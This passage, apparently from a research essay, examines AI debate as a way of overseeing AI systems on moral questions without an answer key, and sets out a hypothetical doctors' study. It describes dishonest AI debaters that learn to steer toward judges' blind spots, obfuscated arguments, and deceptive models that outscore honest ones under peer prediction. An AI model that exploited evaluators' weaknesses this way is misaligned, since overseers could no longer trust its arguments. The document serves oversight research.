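| Steps Bob can choose from | Chance that the doctor misjudges at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

These figures assume the worst case, in which Bob knows where her mistakes are. But training would reward him for finding them. A majority vote wouldn't remove mistakes that the doctors share.

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits showed some steering of this kind. The judge's errors were spread fairly evenly over the digits when it saw random pixels, but when a dishonest program chose some of the pixels, the program's successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the cause was a rule that allowed the programs to reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest program couldn't disprove an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white. The honest program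 still won most games, so steering doesn't always defeat debate, but the dishonest program found the judge's weakness without being told what it was.

People reviewing research by AI systems may face the same problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. In Liu and colleagues' study of persuasive styling, judges were more accurate when they said they had relied on physical evidence, although the sample was small. No kind of reasoning protected them from the styling. A judge of a purely moral dispute has no physical evidence to rely on.

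Misjudged debates may also do lasting damage when the verdicts are used for training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, treat debate as a learning problem in which the debaters see the judge's verdicts but never the true answers. For some problems, a learner with a perfect judge would make at most d mistakes before mastering the task. If the judge gets k debates wrong, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d × k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a few wrong labels add roughly that many mistakes, plus a smaller term, rather than multiplying the total. The d × k result comes from worst cases built for a proof, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice.

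### Allowing for errors nobody has found

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, took this up in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). The post assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

Under the proposed rule, Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up no more than a fraction ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if she has an argument that would still hold if the judge erred on any such set. In the example with 20 steps, she could no longer rely on a single chain and would need several routes to her conclusion, so that Bob couldn't block them all.

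The rule depends on which questions are used to measure the error rate. The doctor might be wrong on 5% of the questions that come up in ordinary hospital work. Debaters trained to win could bring her mostly unusual questions, nearly all from that 5%. The assumption about her error rate would still be true for ordinary work, but it would offer little protection.

Moral questions make this harder. A commenter on the post asked how to measure ε on questions with no known answers. The reply was that a team of experts with plenty of time could give better answers to compare against, or that developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little. The experts' answers are a sensible standard if the right answers are those people reach after long reflection. But if moral truth doesn't depend on what people conclude, the experts could make the same mistake as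 the doctor.

The same commenter suspected that the rule might be too strict, because everything relevant to one narrow question could fit inside the fraction that Bob controls. If ε is 5% of all the questions a doctor faces, questions about age and intensive care probably make up much less than that. Bob could then overwrite every judgement that bears on the case and defeat any argument for either patient. Counting only questions about age would avoid this, but then someone would have to estimate how often doctors are wrong about age.

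Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the human judgements that AI training depends on. Two of the five weak points they identify are that people's judgement is biased and changes with context, and that their values are plural and contested. The error rate ε deals with the first. It has no obvious meaning for the second, because if two thoughtful doctors disagree about age, the theory gives no way to tell which of them is wrong.

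### Arguments too large to check

So far the honest debater has always known where the opponent's argument goes wrong. Barnes and colleagues found that honest debaters often don't know. A dishonest debater can present a very long argument with a small flaw somewhere in it, and the honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues used, an argument counted as correct if no flaw was identified. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it can arise even when the judge makes no mistakes.

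Requiring a debater to write out every step, as in the 2023 theory, makes flaws easier to find but gives up much of debate's efficiency. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents protocols that use one AI system instead of two, though these also rely on an oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept two debaters and gave them different jobs:

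1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice chooses one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim in the same way, until it reaches something a person can judge.

Bob can now win without finding the flaw. If Alice hides it where neither of them can find it, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she won't be able to show that any particular probability is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computation than she does. An honest Alice can also win if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects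 an error in the definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

Suppose a conclusion holds only if 20 independent steps are all true. If each step has a 99% probability of being true, the conclusion has a probability of about 82%. If each has a probability of 97%, this falls to 54%. The argument is unstable because a difference of two percentage points in Bob's estimates greatly changes the probability of the conclusion. Now suppose there are ten independent pieces of evidence, and the conclusion holds if at least six are sound. Lowering the probability that each piece is sound from 90% to 85% reduces the probability of the conclusion only from 99.8% to 99.0%.

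If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe kind of failure, arguing that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. That seems sensible for a long computer program, where a programmer can add more tests until the case is stable. It's less clear what Alice could add in a moral dispute. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* also warns that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, Alice might say that the younger patient has more years to lose and has had less of a normal lifespan so far, but these may be largely the same reason stated twice.

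Hard moral choices also tend to be unstable. The doctor finds her choice difficult because the considerations are nearly balanced, so a slight change in the weight she gives to age would reverse her decision. A protocol that rejects unstable arguments would probably reject the arguments for both the 35-year-old and the 70-year-old, but the hospital would still have to give one of them the bed.

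## Scoring a moral debate without an answer key

Suppose two AI systems debate before many doctors whether age should count in deciding who gets an intensive-care bed, and 80% of the doctors say it should. To learn whether the debate helped, an experimenter needs to know how much of that 80% came from the winning side being right and how much from everything else that favoured it.

### One win rate, two explanations

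A simple model illustrates the difficulty, though real judges needn't follow it. Side A is the claim that age should count in the younger patient's favour, and side B is the claim that it shouldn't. The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and an 80% chance about 1.39.

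log-odds that the judge picks A = b + t, if A is right

log-odds that the judge picks A = b − t, if B is right

Here t is the truth advantage, and b is everything else that favours A, such as the doctors' prior beliefs, the order of the speeches and the debaters' skill.

Suppose t is 1. The 80% win rate then fits b = 0.39 with A right (0.39 + 1 = 1.39) and b = 2.39 with B right (2.39 − 1 = 1.39) equally well. If A is right, the doctors would have favoured A by 60% to 40% without the truth advantage, which raises A's share to 80%. If B is right, they would have favoured A by 92% to 8%, and the truth advantage lowers A's share to 80%. Holding more debates would give a more precise estimate of the 1.39 but would not show how much of it comes from the truth advantage.

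On a factual question, the answer key rules out one of the two explanations. With many factual questions, the experimenter can also estimate t by averaging the log-odds that the right answer wins on each one. If b favours right answers about as often as wrong ones, it cancels out and leaves t. Khan's judges hadn't read the stories they were asked about, so they had little reason to prefer either answer, and the model judges' 76% accuracy suggests a t of about 1.1.

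Swapping the debaters doesn't separate the two explanations. Suppose debater X is better than debater Y, and the difference adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever side X defends. Side A then wins 87% of the time when X defends it and 71% when Y does. Averaging the two log-odds cancels the difference in skill and gives 1.39 again. The effects of the doctors' prejudice about age and of the truth both remain, because neither depends on who defends the answer. The same two explanations could account for the 78% to 86% consistency of Claude 3.5 Haiku's moral verdicts.

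Without a key, the experimenter has to use substitutes. Most of them measure some part of b.

### Rewording and reordering

Even when nobody knows the right answer, it may be clear that two answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built a general method on this. A check consists of a relation P between questions and a relation Q between their correct answers:

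if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) must hold

Some of a model's errors can be detected even when the correct answers are unknown. For example, the chance that more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035 and the chance that half or fewer will be must add up to 100%. If a model gives 60% to both, we can tell before 2035 that it is wrong about at least one.

Their legal tests come closest to moral questions. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered each suspect's criminal record to make it clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. They also tested a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most reversed half of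 its "no violation" predictions. A consistency score therefore depends on how hard the experimenter looks for failures.

For the hospital debate, the experimenter could swap the order of the speeches, change the patients' names and reword the arguments, then count how often the verdict changes. A model can judge each version separately, but a doctor would remember the earlier ones, so she would have to show different versions to different doctors and compare the results. She could also check whether verdicts change in the right direction when the patients' ages change. If the age gap justifies favouring a 35-year-old over a 70-year-old, it should also justify favouring the 35-year-old over an 80-year-old.

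These checks can catch verdicts that depend on presentation, but a doctor with a firm prejudice against old people would pass them all. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing simple checks doesn't justify trusting a model completely.

The experimenter must also decide which changes should not affect the verdict. Almost everyone would agree that changing the patients' names should not. But if she changed whether the older patient had smoked, some doctors would think a different verdict was correct.

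### Judges who begin on opposite sides

She could recruit equal numbers of doctors who think age should count and doctors who think it shouldn't, then see whether debate brings them together:

convergence = gap between the groups before − gap between them after

Suppose that before the debate, 90% of one group of doctors and 10% of the other say that age should count. Afterwards the figures are 70% and 60%, so the gap has fallen from 80 points to 10. A debate that only repeated each doctor's opinion back to her would leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

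Opposed judges also help with b. If the two groups' initial views bias them equally in opposite directions, averaging their log-odds cancels that part of b, but not any bias they share. For example, perhaps nearly all doctors, including those who think age shouldn't count, underestimate how much people of 70 value their remaining years. A debater who exploits this could move both groups towards side A. If age shouldn't count, they would then converge on the wrong answer.

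Failure to converge is also hard to interpret, because the debate may have been poor or the doctors may have a disagreement that no amount of good argument would resolve.

### Second thoughts and approval

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell expect people's direct answers to reflect mainly fast, intuitive judgement, but they want AI systems to learn from slow deliberation as well. The experimenter could therefore compare each doctor's verdict right after the debate with her verdict a month later, when she has had time to reread both sides' arguments.

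The raw rate of agreement can be misleading. If 80% of the doctors choose side A on both occasions, two unrelated sets of verdicts would already agree 68% of the time. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.68) / 0.32 ≈ 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

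A low kappa would suggest that many verdicts had depended on a vivid closing speech or a misreading. But a high one might only show that the doctors remembered their verdicts and stuck to them, since people in Stanley's experiment mostly kept their first decision whatever reasons they read. A separate group of doctors could spend the month considering the question without having seen the debate. If they reached similar conclusions, memory couldn't explain the agreement, though both groups could still share a mistake that further thought hadn't uncovered.

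Another way to score a debate is by endorsement, meaning whether people accept the outcome or the process. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained an AI mediator to write statements of common ground for groups discussing social and political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators. After a debate about the bed, the experimenter could ask supporters of the losing side whether their debater had made their case well. A low rating would show that one side didn't get a proper hearing.

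People can also approve of a debate because it flattered them. The debaters studied by Carro and colleagues often chose the side that the judge's description seemed to favour, and a doctor might well endorse the result of such a debate. Approval depends on who is asked, too. A panel of doctors in their thirties might unanimously approve a rule that patients in their seventies would reject. If a fair procedure is all that makes a moral answer correct, the approval of everyone affected is more than a substitute for an answer key, but the experimenter would have to ask all of them.

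### Answers that are more popular than people expect

People's predictions of how others will vote can contain information that their own votes don't. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) uses the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is famous. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say yes. Suppose 65% of a crowd says yes, but they predicted on average that 80% would. "No" then gets 35% of the votes, though people expected 20%. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed choosing whichever answer is more popular than people predicted, which here is "no".

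If voters behave as the theory assumes, a large enough crowd will find the right answer this way even when most of its members are wrong. The researchers tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting, according to MIT News.

The rule can produce a verdict without an answer key. *Surprising Popularity*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, suggests using it on questions such as the morality of abortion. For the hospital debate, the experimenter would ask each doctor for a verdict and a guess at how many other doctors agree. She might catch a mistake that most of the doctors made but a better-informed minority did not.

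But an answer can be surprisingly popular for other reasons. Suppose 15% of doctors believe that patients with learning disabilities should always go last, but hide this view because they know it is unpopular. Everyone expects about 5% to hold it. In an anonymous vote it would be three times as popular as expected, so the rule would select it even if its supporters knew nothing that other doctors didn't.

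An earlier version of the method had a different purpose. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, wanted people to report their opinions honestly when nobody could check them. The core of the score is:

score = ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

If 40% of doctors say that age shouldn't count and the predicted share was 25%, each of those doctors scores about 0.47. The other 60%, whose predicted share was 75%, each score about −0.22. The full score also rewards accurate predictions. Under Prelec's assumptions, people do best by answering truthfully, even when they believe they are in the minority.

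*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports a test of this in which researchers asked people whether they recognised various brand names and scientific terms, a third of which didn't exist. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. Paying people this way could help an experimenter who suspects that doctors are hiding their real views on age, but it wouldn't show whether those views are right, because a doctor can be honest about a mistaken opinion.

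When the judges are models, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, offer a related method called peer prediction. A small "expert" model estimates how likely a participant was to give its answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the improvement:

score = ln P(other's answer, having read this one) − ln P(other's answer)

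If reading the answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, the score is about 0.92. Informative answers tend to help the expert predict the other answers, and a participant who understands a problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

The method can also reward a shared falsehood. In one test with four participants, honest models scored higher than deceptive ones when only one of the four was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. A much smaller expert resisted the deceivers better. Models from different companies may have learned the same moral error from similar training, in which case the majority could be wrong without any intent to deceive.

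The surprisingly popular rule may also be less useful when the voters are copies of a model. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that the systematic biases the rule relies on in people are much weaker in language models, so it has less to correct in a majority vote.

### Borrowed answer keys

A proxy answer key is a standard that most people would accept, used in place of the missing key. The experimenter could include moral cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, and assign the stronger debater to defend the answer that nearly everyone rejects. If that debater often won, the experimenter would have good reason to distrust the protocol.

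A high score on such cases would mean less, because the judge can ignore the debate and still be right. The experimenter could adapt QuALITY's method of finding hard questions and look for moral cases that people usually get wrong in 45 seconds but nearly everyone agrees on after an hour's thought. It isn't clear how many such cases exist. Near-universal agreement can also be wrong. In some past societies, almost everyone with a say accepted slavery, and a judge there would have scored well by defending it.

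Factual sub-questions provide a better answer key, but for only part of the problem. After the debate, each doctor could estimate the chance that patients like these survive with the bed and without it. Once the hospital knew the outcomes of many similar cases, the experimenter could calculate a Brier score for these estimates. This would catch debaters who win by misleading doctors about medicine. But a doctor could estimate every survival rate perfectly and still give age too much weight.

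The experimenter can also plant flaws. She takes a sound argument, adds a misquotation or an invalid step, and sees whether the judge notices. To allow for judges who object to everything, she subtracts false alarms:

detection = share of flawed arguments flagged − share of sound arguments flagged

A doctor who flags 16 of 20 flawed arguments and 5 of 20 sound ones scores 80% − 25%, or 55 percentage points. The score tests whether judges examine arguments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a similar stress test in which researchers told one model to defend wrong answers to factual questions. The model checking its defences rejected most of them.

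The same paper gives a theory of how many passed checks justify accepting a claim. Each check must have a known chance of exposing the claim if it is false. For example, an organiser might check a conference timetable against one of its 50 requirements, chosen at random. If the timetable breaks any requirement, the check will find a conflict at least one time in 50. A faulty timetable would pass 100 such checks at most about 13% of the time. The theory covers only statements with a definite truth value, and somebody must supply the chance of detection.

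Planted flaws could give a rough estimate of that chance for misquotations and bad logic, but not for the central dispute about age, because the experimenter would have to know the right weight for age to plant an argument that gives it the wrong one.

### Testing a substitute on questions with answers

The best available test of a substitute for an answer key is to compute it on questions that have answers and see whether it tracks accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues did this for forecasts in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They wanted to judge forecasters by how consistent their probabilities were, before anyone knew the outcomes.

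The researchers measured a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against its predictions. For example, if a forecaster gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the same US presidential election, someone can bet against both predictions and profit whoever wins. To measure accuracy, the researchers then calculated the forecasters' Brier scores on questions that were resolved after the models' training ended. They left out forecasters that did worse than random guessing.

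The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across forecasters for some of the ten checks. Lower is better for both, so a correlation near 1 means more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, and a negative correlation means they were less accurate.

| Check | Questions from prediction websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of P × chance of Q given P = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
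| Chance of "P and Q" fits the chances of P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Chances of P and not-P add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Chance of "P or Q" fits the chances of P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

An experimenter who relied on the "P or Q" check would have learned almost nothing from it on one set of questions and been misled by it on the other. The check on conditional probabilities worked best, but it has no obvious counterpart for a verdict on whether age should count. The rewording check is easy to apply to moral debates, but its results were mixed. Earlier work on TruthfulQA also found little or no correlation between consistency under rewording and accuracy.

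Part of the correlation may reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on college exam questions also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The researchers tested a limited range of forecasters and warn that the trends may not hold for future ones.

A substitute for an answer key can also stop working once somebody optimises for it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its probabilities to remove inconsistencies. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably improve on the other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass several of the checks. So a developer who trained moral debaters by rewarding consistency could get consistent debaters without improving their answers.

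Qiu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on peer prediction. They compared models' average scores in each subject with their accuracy, which they measured using answers that the method doesn't use. The correlation was 0.66 across science, mathematics and engineering subjects and 0.33 across the rest. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suggest that the method may work better in the sciences because models' background beliefs differ less in those subjects. If so, it probably works worse on moral questions than on most others.

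The scores also tracked averages much better than single answers. Their correlation with whether an individual answer was correct was at most 0.19, and with the largest expert it was −0.16. The researchers attribute the low values partly to the statistic, which compares a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome.

### What has to carry over

Even if a substitute for an answer key tracks accuracy on factual questions, using it on moral questions assumes that it tracks accuracy there too. Irving and Askell raise a similar question about judges, because skill in one field often doesn't transfer to another, though they think skill at evaluating arguments might transfer.

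The illustrative model makes the assumption more exact. On questions with answers, the experimenter can estimate t and also s, the typical size of b (its standard deviation). Suppose she treats both sides as equally likely to be right before the debate, and b as equally likely to favour either, with values spread in a bell curve around zero. If x is the log-odds that judges pick A, then:

odds that A is right = e^(2xt / s²)

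For the debate that A won 80% of the time, x is 1.39. With t at 1, the result depends heavily on s:

| Typical size of b (s) | Odds that A is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |

So the same win rate could be strong evidence or almost none. If the experimenter measured s on questions about stories the judges hadn't read, she would probably find it small. Doctors' views about age may be much stronger, and she can't measure s there without an answer key.

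Substitutes for an answer key can help by reducing b. Swapping the order removes the effect of order, and recruiting judges with opposed views cancels much of the effect of their prior beliefs. Any bias that nearly all the judges share remains. A researcher can't measure that bias if she can't vary it, and it may be the largest part of b on a moral question. The truth advantage, t, may also be smaller on moral questions. If t is 0, the odds that the winning side is right are 1 to 1 whatever the win rate, because being right then makes no difference to who wins.

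### Testing debate with people

Irving and Askell proposed using people as debaters as well as judges, because the language models of 2019 couldn't hold a useful debate. They wanted each experiment to test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. Testing randomly chosen debaters could give the wrong answer, because an honest beginner might beat a dishonest beginner but lose to a practised liar. They therefore suggested training the debaters first.

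In one prototype, two people saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about it before a judge who couldn't see it. At the end, each debater could reveal one pixel. In informal play, the honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller parts of the picture. Irving and Askell didn't trust the result much, because a judge could ask both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. That is easy for someone describing a real picture and hard for a human liar, but an AI system might have no such difficulty.

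Their more realistic proposal was to have two experts in a field such as law or ethics debate before a layperson, with one of them lying. The answer key would be whatever the two experts, or their field, agreed on. The researchers call this only approximate truth but good enough for useful experiments. On a disputed question in ethics, however, the experts may not agree on an answer to use as the key.

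They tried the format informally on computer science questions. In an early debate, the judge picked the liar because she had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a later one, the judge could ask questions throughout. Other people, who couldn't pick up clues from the debaters' faces, then read the transcript, and all of them identified the honest debater.

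Irving and Askell also suggested testing whether teams judge better than individuals, whether training improves judges, and whether some styles of debate are easier to judge. They were content with relative results. A finding that one form of debate works better than another may still apply to more advanced systems, even if the estimate of how often debate finds the truth doesn't. Researchers studying a moral question could also reasonably hope for relative results at most.

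### A study of the intensive-care bed

An experimenter could combine these measures in one study of whether age should count. She would begin with questions that have answers, because she needs to know which substitutes deserve attention:

1. **Calibrate the substitutes.** She prepares 12 versions of the debate protocol, varying the number of rounds, the word limit and the debaters. Doctors judge each version on disputed medical claims with documented answers. She records the doctors' accuracy and every substitute measure, and keeps the measures that rank the versions in roughly the same order as accuracy does. She then repeats this on disputed legal questions with settled answers, to see whether the relation survives a change of subject.
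2. **Recruit opposed judges.** She surveys doctors and recruits 300 who think that age should count and 300 who think it shouldn't. Each records how confident she is.
3. **Fix the facts.** Every doctor receives the same sheet, which says that both patients have the same chance of leaving hospital alive with the bed and the same lower chance without it. It also gives their expected remaining years of life, so that the debaters have less room to exploit the ambiguity in "chance of survival".
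4. **Assign the doctors at random.** Equal numbers from each side go into three groups of 200. One group reads a debate, another reads a written case for each answer without rebuttals, and the third has the fact sheet and the same amount of time to think. Across the debates, each debater defends both answers and speaks first half the time.
5. **Mix in proxy keys.** The first two groups also judge a disputed medical claim, a moral case on which nearly everyone agrees after reflection, and an argument with or without a planted flaw. The doctors don't know which items have a key.
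6. **Ask again.** After reaching a verdict, each doctor guesses how the other doctors voted and says whether her side received a fair hearing. A month later she reads both cases again, takes as long as she likes and gives another verdict.

The calibration would be rough. If a substitute's correlation with accuracy were 0.6 across the 12 versions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.87. The main study would be more precise but still not very sensitive. With 100 doctors from each side in each group, the margin of error on the gap between the two sides would be about 14 percentage points.

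Suppose that after the debate, 70% of the doctors who started in favour of counting age still support it, and 45% of those who started against it now support it too. Among doctors who saw only the fact sheet, the figures are 88% and 14%. The gap is 25 points with the debate and 74 points without it, so the debate brought the two sides closer. If the gap were back to 70 points a month later, the experimenter should suspect that the speeches had swayed the doctors only briefly. If it stayed near 25, she would have better evidence that the arguments had changed their considered views.

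She could then try to work out which side is right. The log-odds for counting age are about 0.85 in one group and −0.20 in the other, with an average of 0.32. If the calibration gave t = 0.8 and s = 1, the formula would give a probability of about 63% that age should count. If doctors' shared prejudices about age made s = 3, the probability would be 51%, and her study of 600 doctors would have provided almost no evidence about who should get the bed.

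She would have some reason to prefer debate if doctors who read debates caught more planted flaws than doctors who read two separate cases, and more often resisted a skilled argument for an answer that nearly everyone rejects. The reason would be stronger if those measures had also been correlated with accuracy on the medical and legal questions.

She could also look for a shared prejudice by adding judges who are unlikely to have it, such as 200 people over 70. If their verdicts matched the doctors', bias towards the young would be a less likely explanation for the result. If they didn't, she would know that the judges' age or profession affects the outcome. She would still have to decide which group had judged better, and older patients have a stake in the answer too.
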